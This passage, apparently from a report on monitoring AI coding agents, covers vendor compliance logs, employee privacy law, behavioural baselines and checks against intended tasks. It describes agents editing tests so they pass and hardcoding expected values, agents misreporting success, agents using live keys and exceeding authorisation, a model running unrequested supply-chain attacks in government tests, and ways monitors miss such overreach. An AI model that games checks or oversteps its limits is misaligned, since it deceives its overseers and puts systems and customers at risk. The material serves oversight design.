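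The account names in these records can mislead. Claude Code's events normally name the employee's own Claude account, because the agent has no separate one. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a field that marks an action as an agent's and another that links it to the agent's session. But when an agent running on a laptop uploads code with the engineer's login, the code host can record the upload as the engineer's. When Claude Code uses a developer key or another cloud company's service, the only identifiers in its events are an anonymous installation number and the session identifier, unless the employer adds the employee's identity.

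OpenAI combines the two kinds of record for its own staff. When security software on a computer flags unusual activity by Codex, an AI agent examines the original request, the tool calls, the approvals, the results and any network decisions. The security team then reviews the agent's analysis. OpenAI doesn't report how often this analysis is right.

### Which sessions reach the compliance logs

Whether the Compliance API covers a Claude Code session depends on where the session runs and how the employee signs in. Once the company has enabled the API, Anthropic captures sessions on employees' computers that use a Claude Enterprise account. The API does not return Claude Code's cloud sessions, sessions that use a key from the developer console, sessions that reach the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or sessions for which the company has arranged that Anthropic retain no data. It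 does return cloud sessions from Cowork and Claude Tag, so a company cannot assume that cloud sessions are treated the same way across Anthropic's products.

OpenAI now says on its help site that its compliance service covers Codex on employees' computers, including the command-line tool and code editors, as well as in the cloud. OpenAI's account of its own setup supports this, saying that the required workspace sign-in makes Codex activity available in the compliance logs. But PromptArmor wrote in May 2026, five days before that account was published, that the service did not cover local use, and quoted OpenAI: "Usage in local environments is not available." PromptArmor was probably quoting an older statement.

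Compliance exports may still omit some sessions, depending on how the user signs in. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Governance APIs*, says that Codex sessions using a developer key do not appear in them. This comes from a personal blog rather than from OpenAI, but if it is correct, automated jobs that use such keys would be missing from the exports. A company can check this by running a harmless session with each sign-in method and looking for it in the export.

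OpenAI's *Governance* lists prompts, replies and details such as the user, time and model among the records in the compliance export, but it doesn't mention tool calls. A company that relied on this export alone might therefore have an engineer's request but not the command that followed. Codex's OpenTelemetry export includes approvals and tool results.

GitHub keeps two records that an administrator could confuse. Its audit log covers changes to Copilot's settings and agents' activity on the GitHub website, but GitHub says the log leaves out local sessions and their prompts. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a newer service that covers prompts, replies and tool calls from cloud agents, the command-line tool and several code editors. This service is available only to large customers that manage their employees' GitHub accounts centrally.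 They can stream the data to their own systems or download the last 48 hours of it.

Retention periods differ even more. Anthropic keeps captured local transcripts for six years unless the company sets its own period, while GitHub keeps audit log events for 180 days. Vaughan gives a 30-day limit for Codex. A company that wants the same retention period for all its agents may have to shorten one vendor's period and copy another's records before they expire.

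### How much of the employee's work to record

A log of an agent's work also records the behaviour of the person directing it. In the payment case, it shows when the engineer began work, what they asked for, how long they spent reading an approval request, and how often they corrected the agent. Claude Code measures the time a person spends actively using it, including typing and reading replies, and its events include the employee's email address when available.

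The strongest argument for recording everything is that the same command can have several causes, and only the request and the tool results help to distinguish them. Companies may also discover an incident weeks later, when turning on fuller logs will not recover the earlier session. These records can also protect the engineer. If the laptop contacted the live payment system under the engineer's login, the prompt may be the only evidence that the engineer did not ask for this.

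Prompts can contain a lot of information unrelated to security. An engineer may ask the agent to explain something a colleague would expect them to know, paste a message from a customer, or mention an illness that caused a delay. Anthropic warns that its transcripts leave credentials and personal data unmasked. If employees expect a manager to read their questions, some will ask fewer, and others will use private accounts, which leave the company with no record.

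The dashboards that track costs can also rank people, which tempts companies to reuse the data for performance reviews. Anthropic suggests measuring productivity by counting added and removed lines of code. OpenAI leaves that figure out of its compliance data, calling it "a bit of a noisy proxy for productivity" that can encourage the wrong behaviour. OpenAI is right, since an engineer can raise the count by accepting needlessly long code. But it offers companies the number of sessions and messages per user, which is just as easy to misuse. An engineer who solves the payment fault in one prompt would score lower on messages than one who needs ten.

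A company can record commands and file paths for every session, and prompts and tool results only where agents can reach sensitive systems. Security staff can store the prompts and tool results separately, open them only for a named incident, and involve a second person when they do. Managers need team totals for budgeting, but not an individual's prompts. Keeping prompts and tool results for only a short period limits the damage if someone steals the log, although the period has to be long enough to cover incidents that the company discovers late.

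A drawback of these restrictions is that a monitor allowed to read prompts only after an incident cannot use them to detect one. The company could have software compare prompts with actions and show security staff only the sessions it flags, so that people see fewer conversations. This is still monitoring, and employees should know about it.

The settings can make such limits harder to keep. For example, Cowork events include the paths of folders that an employee connects to a task, even when an administrator has excluded all content. A folder name such as "medical-appeal" could reveal private information about the employee. Anthropic recommends filtering these paths in the employer's logging system if they might be sensitive.

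### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to these logs because they relate to an identifiable person. It still applies when the prompt text is removed, if the log contains the employee's email address or account number. Under Article 5, a company must have a specific purpose for the data, collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete data that it no longer needs in identifiable form. A vendor's default setting is therefore not enough to justify keeping prompts for six years.

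The company also needs a legal basis under Article 6. Consent is seldom suitable, because an employee cannot easily refuse an employer. Many companies would rely on their legitimate interest in security, which they have to weigh against the employee's interests and rights. If a company collected prompts to investigate incidents, using them later to rank engineers would be a new purpose that needs its own justification. Employees have a right to know about the monitoring and can request a copy of their data.

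Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any data processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. European regulators' guidelines on these assessments list systematic monitoring of employees' workstations and internet activity as an example. Recording all prompts and commands is similar enough that a company should do the assessment before it starts recording. Article 88 also lets member states add their own rules for employment, so one policy for the whole EU may not be enough.

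The European Court of Human Rights has treated the content of messages as more sensitive than the fact that someone sent them. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company dismissed an employee after reading his personal messages on an account he had opened for customer enquiries. The court did not forbid workplace monitoring, but it found a violation of his right to private life, partly because the national courts had not established whether he knew in advance that the company might read the messages themselves. The judgment concerns human conversations rather than prompts to an agent, but the same distinction is a good reason to give one justification for recording times and tool names and another for recording prompt text.

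The UK has kept most of the GDPR's principles in its own law. In 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, published guidance that tells employers to define their purpose for monitoring workers, use the least intrusive means of achieving it, and explain the monitoring in terms workers can understand. For a coding agent, that explanation should say whether the company records prompts, since few employees will guess this from a notice about "usage data".

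### German works councils and the EU AI Act

In a German company with a works council, the elected body that represents employees, management cannot introduce such monitoring alone. Section 87(1), number 6, of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so promising to use telemetry only for security does not exempt a company. Even Claude Code's default events would probably be covered, because they link actions to named employees.

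If management and the council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Their agreement can set out who may read the logs, how long the company keeps them and whether managers may use them in reviews. It cannot lower the general standard of data protection, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024.

How employees access a tool can affect whether their employer can use it to monitor them. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's claim over ChatGPT, which employees were using through a browser with private accounts. The employer had no access to the data that the provider recorded, so it could not use the data for monitoring. A company that requires employees to sign in to its own workspace and exports their sessions does have such data and could use it to monitor them.

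The EU AI Act adds duties for some of the software that reads these logs. Annex III classes AI systems as high-risk, with narrow exceptions, if they are intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of people at work. An AI tool that scores engineers from their prompts almost certainly meets this description, though a plain event log does not. A tool that checks only whether an agent broke a rule is harder to classify, because deciding whether the engineer told the agent to break it also means judging the engineer's conduct.

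Under Article 26, an employer that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The GDPR and the German co-determination rules already apply.

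## How an agent's typical behaviour becomes a baseline

A company can use the same logs that help an investigator reconstruct one session to learn what agents usually do across thousands of sessions. A behavioural baseline is a description of what an agent usually does in a given setting, and the company compares new sessions against it. In the payment case, the agent came across payments.env, a file of credentials, while repairing the retry code. With enough records, the company can count how often agents read such files during repairs and judge whether this session was unusual.

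IT departments also use "baseline" to mean a baseline configuration, which is the set of settings a company has chosen and approved for every machine, such as a sandbox that is always on. A behavioural baseline is an estimate from past sessions, and nobody has approved the behaviour it describes. If agents read credentials files in half of all repairs, then reading them is typical, even if the company forbids it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses the similar term "behavioral envelope" for limits that designers declare in advance, which makes it a kind of policy rather than a behavioural baseline.

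### From user profiles to system calls

Computer security has used behavioural baselines for decades. James Anderson suggested in a 1980 report that departures from a user's habits could reveal an intruder. Dorothy Denning turned the idea into a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her system would keep a statistical profile of each user's normal activity, such as how often their logins failed, and report activity that did not fit the profile. She assumed that anyone exploiting a system's weakness would have to use it abnormally. The research institute SRI later built a monitor called NIDES, which learned profiles for individual users, groups, remote computers and the system as a whole.

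Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of people. They recorded the order of a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. For each call, they noted which calls followed it within a short window. In their example of eight consecutive calls, looking up to three calls ahead gives 18 pairs to check. Replacing one call produces four pairs missing from the record, a mismatch of 22%.

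They then built a record of normal behaviour for sendmail, a program that delivers email, by sending 112 test messages that varied in length, content and destination. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries in the record, and almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. When they ran real attacks, one caused mismatches in 4.1% of the checks and another in 0.3%. Because they had kept adding normal patterns until none were missing, the experiment does not show how often ordinary mail on a busy server would have caused a false alarm.

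Forrest and colleagues argued that the method could work because the code of most programs is static, so system calls occur at fixed places in it. The method could not detect anything if normal behaviour included every possible sequence of calls. They also expected it to miss an intruder who used another person's account.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why companies rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions on their networks, despite years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding meaningful exceptions. Normal network traffic varies enormously, false alarms waste analysts' time, and good test data are scarce. A detector also reports only that something is different, so the analyst has to work out whether it matters. They advised looking for a specific threat instead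 of anything unusual.

Agents make several of these problems worse. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran three agent-based demonstration applications 25 times each. Two of them each produced 25 different traces, and the third produced 22. These were not coding agents, and variety in whole traces does not rule out a baseline. Forrest and colleagues expected most complete runs of a program to be new, and their method relied on regularity only over short stretches. An agent may have less of that regularity too, since it can search the project before an edit, after it or not at all.

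In one respect, agents are easier to monitor than network traffic. The log can include the employee's request, which may explain an unusual action.

### Choosing the comparison group

A company first has to decide which past sessions to compare a new session with. It can group them by model version, scaffold, repository, kind of task or employee.

The model and scaffold affect the baseline because they change how an agent works. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, used the dedicated editing tool far more in Claude Code than in a generic scaffold, so ordinary work in one would look strange against a baseline from the other. The design of individual tools may also matter. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compares how often, and when in a run, coding agents call tools under different tool designs.

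The repository determines which files and addresses are normal. The kind of task determines much of what else is normal, because an agent replacing old keys has to open files that an agent fixing a typo does not need. A baseline for each employee is the most intrusive choice because it profiles how one person works.

Narrower groups are more relevant but contain fewer sessions. A company with three model versions, two scaffolds, 40 repositories and five kinds of task would have 1,200 combinations, so 24,000 sessions would leave an average of 20 in each. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns in agents' traces. Its investigating agent has instructions not to generalise from fewer than 20 traces and to claim high confidence only above 100. These are rules of thumb, and a baseline for rare actions needs far more traces.

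The company can avoid much of this problem by using a different comparison group for each question. It can compare network addresses with all sessions in the same repository, editing habits with all sessions using the same model and scaffold, and access to credentials with all sessions involving the same kind of task. If a group is too small, the company can use a broader one and mark the result as less certain.

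Sessions are hard to classify by kind of task. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 11,579 sessions in code editors, which found that developers rarely specify a task at the start and instead refine their requests as they go. A session that begins as a repair may end as a key replacement, so classifying each request separately is safer than labelling the whole session by its first prompt. Because employees can also word a request to fall into a permissive group, a company might take the kind of task from the ticket that assigned the work.

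### Choosing what to count

Raw commands vary too much to count directly, because two agents can run the same test with slightly different text. A monitor has to sort actions into categories, called features. Useful features for the payment company would be whether the session read a credentials file, which programs it ran, which addresses it contacted, how many of its requests were refused, and the order of its actions.

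Badertdinov and Golubev give an example of such categories for coding agents. Their software labels each tool call with one main operation, such as searching the project, reading a file, changing a file or running a formal test. For changes, it also records whether the agent created, edited or deleted something, and whether the target was a test file. Identifying test files would help in the payment case by separating a repair of the retry code from an edit to the expected number of charges in the test. They include rejected commands in their totals, and a security monitor should too, because a series of refused attempts can be the clearest sign of overreach.

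*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) records the order of actions by turning each session into a string of symbols from a set of 13, with separate symbols for a clean edit, a second edit to the same file, a failed test and a passed test. The payment repair would become a short string that includes a failed test, then a setup step, then an edit, then another test. A company could then count short sequences of these symbols, much as Forrest and colleagues did with system calls.

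These categories work only if the log contains the details behind them, and Claude Code's default events leave out commands and file paths. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested how well detectors could distinguish attacked sessions from harmless ones with and without such content. The detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. With only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for each call's arguments, they scored about 0.64. With the text of the arguments and responses, they scored above 0.89. Zavrak's explanation is that these attacks mostly change the content of tool calls and leave the outward pattern alone.

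### A worked example

Suppose the payment company has records of 2,000 sessions in which agents fixed bugs and 50 in which they did key rotation, which means replacing old keys with new ones. Suppose also that agents read a credentials file in six of the bug-fixing sessions and 45 of the key rotation sessions.

The simplest estimate of how common the action is would be the number of sessions that contain it, k, divided by the number of sessions, n. But if an action had never occurred, this would give a probability of zero, as though it were impossible. Add-one smoothing avoids that by pretending to have seen one extra session with the action and one without it:

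p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The action's surprise is then −log₂ p bits. An action as likely as heads in a coin toss has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further bit means the action is half as likely.

| Comparison group | Sessions | Read a credentials file | Smoothed frequency | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 2,000 | 6 | 7/2,002 = 0.35% | 8.2 bits |
| Key rotations | 50 | 45 | 46/52 = 88% | 0.2 bits |
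| Both together | 2,050 | 51 | 52/2,052 = 2.5% | 5.3 bits |

The same action is very unusual during a bug fix but ordinary during a key rotation. If the company measures the two groups separately and flags everything above 8 bits, it will flag the read in the payment repair. If it combines the groups, it will miss that read. Lowering the threshold to 5 bits would catch it, but on these records it would flag all 51 sessions, 45 of which were key rotations that required the action.

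A missing action can also be informative. A key rotation that never reads a credentials file has a frequency of 6/52, or about 12%, and a surprise of 3.1 bits. This is too common to flag by itself, but it could prompt someone to check that the agent replaced the key.

The 8.2-bit result for bug fixes is uncertain. If one more of the 2,000 sessions had included such a read, the surprise would have been 7.97 bits, just below the threshold. With only six cases, the true frequency could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 0.65%. A company should therefore treat scores near the threshold as roughly equal.

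Small groups have the opposite weakness. In a project with ten past sessions, an action that has never occurred gets a frequency of 1/12 and a surprise of only 3.6 bits. An 8-bit threshold cannot flag anything until the group contains 254 sessions.

### Setting a threshold and renewing the baseline

A threshold of 8 bits corresponds to one session in 256 for a single feature. If a monitor checked 100 independent features, and each had a value that occurs once in 256 sessions, about a third of all ordinary sessions would reach the threshold on at least one feature. The company can reduce this by counting only features that matter for security, or by setting a higher threshold for harmless ones. Adding the scores together is risky, because it counts the same event twice when features are related. For example, an agent that reads a live key and then contacts the live payment system has done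 two unusual things, but the second is hardly surprising after the first.

A company can choose the threshold by trial. It builds the baseline from three months of sessions, scores the following month against it, and counts the flags its security staff would have had to read.

The baseline also has to change as the work does, for instance by dropping sessions older than 90 days. But if it always adapts, gradually worsening behaviour can become part of it. Suppose the rate at which agents read credentials files during repairs doubles every month. Each doubling lowers the surprise by one bit, so after four months it falls from 8.2 bits to about 4.2, and the monitor may never flag the change. To catch such a change, the company can keep an old baseline unchanged and compare each new one with it.

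Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour by running a program under artificial conditions and by tracing it in live use. A company can do both with agents. A fixed set of test tasks produces clean sessions under known conditions, and the company can repeat the tasks whenever the software changes. Live sessions show what employees actually ask for, but they also include any errors and overreach that occurred.

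### From "unusual" to "suspect"

A high surprise does not itself show that anything is wrong. The inference needs four premises:

1. The comparison group consists of sessions like this one.
2. The action is rare in that group.
3. Most sessions in the group were proper.
4. Improper actions are more often rare than proper ones are.

If all four hold, the session deserves a closer look. Counting supports only the claim that the action is rare, so the company has to establish the rest in other ways. How many flagged sessions are improper also depends on how common improper sessions are overall.

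The first example is the small live charge that the company ordered after the repair, using an approved key. If none of 2,000 earlier sessions had made a live charge, the surprise is 11 bits, the highest score this baseline can produce, even though the action is proper. Improper actions may still be rare more often than proper ones, so this example does not refute the argument. But the company should ask about a flagged action before it imposes a penalty. Here, a reviewer could find the answer in a minute by reading the engineer's request. If such charges become routine, the company can give them their own baseline, as it did for key rotations.

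Improper actions can also be common, like the edit to the expected number of charges. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that oversteps its authorisation on a task will often do so again on the same task. The study gave agents each task four times. On tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. If a company's employees repeatedly give agents the same task, an improper shortcut could therefore appear in most of the records. The assumption that most past sessions were proper would then be false, and a monitor that looks for rare behaviour would miss the shortcut.

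After a model update, a new session is no longer comparable with the earlier sessions in its comparison group. If the new version searches configuration files more thoroughly, reads of credentials files might rise from 0.35% to 8% of bug fixes, and the monitor would flag 160 of the next 2,000 sessions for a change that no employee made. The company may not know about the update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers change model weights, safety policies and serving systems without changing the address that customers use. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible example. An effect appeared in all eight runs of a GPT-4o experiment in May and in none of the eight runs in June, although the protocol and the named model version were identical. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation,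 but one case with eight runs can't support so strong a claim, since the provider might have changed something around the model instead.

Companies usually respond by staging updates. They give the new version to a few engineers, keep everyone else on the old one, and build a separate baseline from the trial. Thirty engineers who each start five repair sessions a day would exceed 254 sessions in two days. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic checks that block an update until someone has reviewed any violation of the company's standards.

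*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of how much an update changes an agent's behaviour. The company gives the old and new versions the same fixed set of requests and records the type of outcome for each, such as answering, declining, or passing the decision to a person. The drift, D, is the share of requests for which the two outcomes differ. If 14 out of 200 requests end differently, D is 7%, and someone should examine those 14, since the changes may be improvements. The measure misses changes within one type of outcome. An agent that used to repair the retry code and now alters the test would count as "completed" both times, so *RADE* recommends also scoring whether the work is correct.

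New employees are hard to monitor mainly if the company keeps a separate baseline for each person. After three sessions, any new action has a smoothed frequency of 1/5 and a surprise of 2.3 bits, so the monitor cannot flag anything. Without smoothing, it would flag every new action. A baseline for the whole team avoids both problems, but the monitor may flag newcomers more often than their colleagues, because people learning a project ask agents to open files that others already know. If security staff treat these flags as signs of misconduct, they will penalise people for being new.

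The baseline may also contain overreach from the start. Suppose agents had read credentials files without authorisation in 400 of the 2,000 bug fixes before monitoring began. The smoothed frequency is then 20% and the surprise is 2.3 bits, so the read in the payment repair looks normal. Renewing the baseline makes this worse if the company adds every session that the monitor did not flag.

A company can guard against this by reviewing sessions before they enter the baseline, but a random sample can easily miss rare faults. If a reviewer reads 100 random sessions and finds no overreach, up to about 3% of all sessions could still contain it, or 60 out of 2,000. It is much more efficient to review every session that touched credentials, live systems or customer data, and a smaller random sample of the rest. In the example, the reviewer would need to check only six bug fixes to learn whether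 any of those reads had been proper.

### How well detectors work on agents' traces

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea closest to a behavioural baseline. Its system learns from normal traces the order in which an agent calls tools and the conditions that connect the steps. It then flags a trace if the order is new, or if the order is familiar but the content does not fit, as when a patient with foot pain is sent to the ear, nose and throat department. The researchers tested it on simulated agents for a clinic and a purchasing department, and generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each.

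For the clinic, the best version used the language model DeepSeek-V3 and caught 96.3% of the abnormal traces. Without a learned profile, DeepSeek-V3 caught 77.7%, so the profile helped. Liu and colleagues do not state a false-alarm rate, but their published scores are consistent with a test that had equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces. On that assumption, the best version flagged about 3% of normal traces, while a version with the smaller Gemma-3-27B flagged about 36%. Both versions used the same baseline method, so a company's test results with one model may not hold for another.

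Liu and colleagues also tried the system on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, while the company's testers attacked it. They report that the system detected 132 of 140 planted disturbances to the order of steps, but they give no false-alarm rate for this test. The agent also followed a fixed five-stage workflow, which is much more regular than an engineer's requests. Another weakness is that new traces can add relationships between tools to the profile but never remove them. If a company's old sessions include overreach, that pattern stays in the profile until someone rebuilds it from cleaner data.

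Zavrak's best detector reached an AUROC of 0.975, but his result on how researchers test detectors is more useful. Many studies split sessions at random into training and test sets, so the same tasks appear in both, and a detector can score well by recognising the task. When Zavrak kept the tasks separate, one detector's score fell from 0.898 to 0.640 without access to content, and from 0.992 to 0.891 with it. Employees bring new tasks every week, so the lower scores better indicate how a detector would perform in practice.

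Even these results may be too optimistic for a workplace. In Zavrak's main dataset, the harmless sessions came from eight models, while all the attacks targeted a single model, so a detector could improve its score by recognising that model's habits. The detector also learned from labelled attacks, whereas a company that relies on a baseline usually has few or none. Zavrak mentions an earlier detector, trained on about 35,000 synthetic traces in the OpenTelemetry format, that flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

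*AgentGuardian* (2026) learns access rules from harmless runs and can use them to refuse an action instead of only flagging it. Its test covered two applications, with 80 harmless scenarios and 20 that broke the rules. With so few violations, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14% even if the test had caught them all. Some of the wrongful refusals occurred because legitimate behaviour differed from the sampled runs, and the paper concludes that the method needs a broader sample. A company would face the same problem with every new project.

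*MAADBench* (2026) compared many detectors with random guessing on systems of several cooperating agents. BlindGuard, which was designed for such systems, and LOF, a standard way to find outliers, showed no sign of beating chance on any of four measures. Isolation Forest, another standard method, beat chance on all four, as did Gemma 4 language models that received no examples. A detector that beats chance can still be too inaccurate to use.

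Omissions are especially hard to detect. If the agent in the payment case reported success without running the last part of the test, its trace would look like that of any short repair. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) explains that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, and therefore compares each step with a reference built only from successful runs. Asking a language model to judge does not solve the problem. In a study of false claims of success that the paper cites, no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies scored above 0.65 AUROC.

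Another approach leaves the judgement to people. *Hodoscope* (2026) summarises each action without its task-specific details and places similar actions close together on a map, where a person can inspect any point. It needs no list of known misbehaviour. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 rated an improper use of a project's history as routine and recognised the problem only after the researchers described what to look for. The map can draw attention to such actions, but someone has to spend time reading it.

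None of these studies tested an anomaly detector on employees' everyday coding sessions, although researchers have collected real sessions for other purposes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* examined 20,574 sessions to learn how agents frustrate developers. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) searched 18,922 sessions from routine software development for unnecessary precautions. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected sessions from hundreds of users and eight agents, but about 69% of its data came from Claude Code, partly because the collection tool supported that agent first. A baseline built from this data would mostly describe Claude Code.

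A company can produce some of the missing evidence itself by scoring a month of its own sessions against a baseline from earlier months, then having someone read the flagged sessions and a random sample of the others. If it adds staged sessions in which testers deliberately have an agent overreach, it can also estimate how much the detector misses. Some of the staged sessions have to look ordinary, such as the edit to the expected number of charges, because testing only conspicuous attacks would make the baseline look better than it is.

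## How actions are checked against the intended task

An engineer asks a coding agent to "Fix the failing payment retry test", and the agent changes the test's expected number of charges from one to two. A baseline built from past sessions would not flag this change. Detecting the fault requires knowing what the engineer wanted, but the request states only part of that, and the engineer expected the agent to understand the rest.

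### The parts of an intended task

A monitor can check an action against the intended task more easily if the company divides the task into five parts.

| Part | In the payment case | Where a monitor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the request | The retry test should pass | The prompt |
| Evident purpose | Customers pay once, however many attempts a payment needs | The test, the ticket, the project's documents |
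| Means allowed | Edit the retry code, run tests, install listed packages | The instruction file, the permission rules |
| Systems in scope | The project folder and the provider's test server | The sandbox settings, the approved addresses |
| Standing rules | Agents never use live keys | Company policy |

The purpose of a task helps a monitor interpret the engineer's request, but it doesn't expand the means or systems the agent may use, or loosen the rules it must follow. The engineer can change some parts of the task during the session, for example by supplying a test key, so the monitor has to read later messages too. Text in a package's documentation can't change the task, because its author has no authority over it.

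All five parts together may still leave a choice open. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and context do not settle what the agent should do. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request without saying whether to pay or decline it. The agent should ask, because paying without asking would be a guess even if the user turned out to be happy with the result.

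### Four hard cases

Changing the test to expect two charges satisfies the wording of the request but defeats its purpose, unless the test itself is wrong. For example, if the company had started to take a deposit and a balance as separate payments, the old number would be out of date and the edit would be correct. The agent needs evidence of what customers should pay, and it should tell the engineer if the test and the project's documents disagree.

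Upgrading a shared library can fit both the wording and the purpose of a task and still affect systems outside its scope. Suppose a newer version of the library that sends payment requests would stop the double charges. If only this project uses that copy of the library, the upgrade is an ordinary repair, provided company rules allow the new version. If 20 other services use the same copy, the agent would be changing all of them for an engineer who asked about one test, even if the edited file is inside the project folder.

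Using the live key is easy to judge because it breaks a standing rule. A colleague's personal key to the test server is a harder case. The colleague never offered the key, and being able to read it does not give the agent permission to use it, even though no customer would be charged and the rule about live keys does not apply. A key provided in the project's setup instructions for developers to use in tests is different, because the company issued it for that purpose.

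Suppose the agent notices that refunds are a cent too low and also fixes that. Many engineers would be pleased, but the colleague who reviews the pull request has to check a change that nobody requested, and may miss it among the edits to the retry code. The agent could have mentioned the fault in its report instead. A monitor should probably log the extra fix without blocking it, since the change is visible and easy to undo.

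### Why serving the task is not enough

One could defend almost any of these actions by arguing that the engineer's request permitted every step needed to fulfil it, and that the action was one of those steps. This argument is partly right, since nobody lists every file an agent may open, and an agent that needed explicit permission for each step would be useless.

But this engineer has no right to waive the company's rule on live keys, and so cannot permit the agent to break it. People who ask for a result also usually accept that it may have to wait. The engineer would rather hear that the last check needs a test key than learn that the agent had charged real cards. The agent didn't need the live key, because it could have asked for a different key.

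The argument that a request permits any step that serves the task is especially unsuitable as a rule for a monitor. Overreach is by definition an action taken to complete the task, so a monitor that checks only whether an action serves the task will approve every case of it. The monitor also has to check whether the action stays within the limits on what the agent may do. One could revise the argument to say that a request permits only the steps a reasonable employer would expect, but that reintroduces the limits.

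In some tests, current models act outside the scope of their task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an example in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or a supplier that the target relies on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

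AISI used a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters against misuse) switched off. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would leave its scope while repairing a payment test at work. But Astra's rate was more than four times the older model's, so a company should not assume that a more capable model will keep more closely to its task.

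### Permissions derived from the task

A company can turn the intended task into temporary permission rules. Before the agent starts, a person or a separate model reads the request and lists the files, commands and addresses that the task should need. During that session, the scaffold holds any call outside the list for approval, and it discards the list at the end. The list can only narrow what the company's managed settings allow.

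For the payment repair, the agent might be allowed to read the whole project except for credentials files, edit the retry code but not the retry test, run the tests and contact the provider's test server. The scaffold would then stop the agent from using its editing tool to change the number of charges the test expects. If the test was out of date, the agent would have to ask. The sandbox would have to enforce the same limits on shell commands.

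Whoever writes the list of permissions should do so before the agent reads any web pages or package documentation. Instructions planted in those sources then cannot add to the list, though they can still lead the agent to misuse the permissions already on it.

The main difficulty is predicting what the work will need. Nobody knew that the test depended on a missing package until the agent ran it. A narrow list produces many approval requests, which people soon stop reading, while a broad one permits much of what the company wanted to prevent. A model that writes the list can also misread the request. This method works best for routine tasks, such as replacing old keys, because the company can write one list and reuse it.

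### A stated reason for every command

The text of a command often doesn't reveal its purpose. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that disables line 22 of a test file by turning it into a comment, then runs the tests. The agent may be exploring, or it may have switched off a check that it could not satisfy. The paper's scaffold, also called EPISTEME, runs a shell command only if the model declares the type of action and gives a reason.

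EPISTEME has the model declare a command's type and give a reason, in free text of at least 20 characters. Three of the seven types are for commands that should change nothing: collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The others cover setup, lasting changes, undoing a change and cleaning up. EPISTEME runs the command, compares the project's files before and after, and records a contradiction if, for example, a command declared as read-only changed a file. It keeps its journal where the agent cannot edit it.

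The researchers tested EPISTEME on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass these tests only by cheating, so it should report the faulty test instead. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. In 44 of these (90%), the agent disclosed the cheating in its stated reasons. One agent wrote that it was adding "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values" to pass the tests.

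Comparing declared types with actual effects added little, because it found mismatches in only three runs and the stated reasons had already exposed all three. Many of the agents cheated with the file-editing tools. EPISTEME assigns the type for those tools itself, so there was no declared type to check.

The 90% figure does not measure how well a company would detect cheating, because the researchers had already identified the cheating runs and the calls responsible before two people read the reasons for those calls. A company would have to find the same calls among thousands of harmless ones, and the study gives no false-alarm rate. The researchers also did not compare the results with those from an ordinary scaffold, in which the agents' usual messages might have disclosed just as much.

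If the agent in the payment case ran the last part of the test with the live key, it might declare the command as verification and give the reason "run the full retry test with the key from payments.env". Security staff could search for such a reason, but they would find nothing wrong by comparing files, because a charge changes the payment provider's records, not the project's files. If the agent mistook the live key for a test key, its reason would also sound innocent.

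### Tracing a call back to the request

ProvenanceGuard, the system that She and colleagues built, looks for evidence that supports a tool call. It applies three checks before the call runs, and uses a language model for the judgements:

1. Does the tool suit the current step? If a user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel and it chooses the tool for sending money, ProvenanceGuard blocks the call.
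2. Do the details come from the user's request or from an earlier result? An amount of $300 would fail here, but $1,700 would pass if the user had mentioned owing two months' rent at $850.
3. Does the context leave only one reasonable action? The model answers this without seeing the action that the agent has proposed, so that it does not simply look for a justification.

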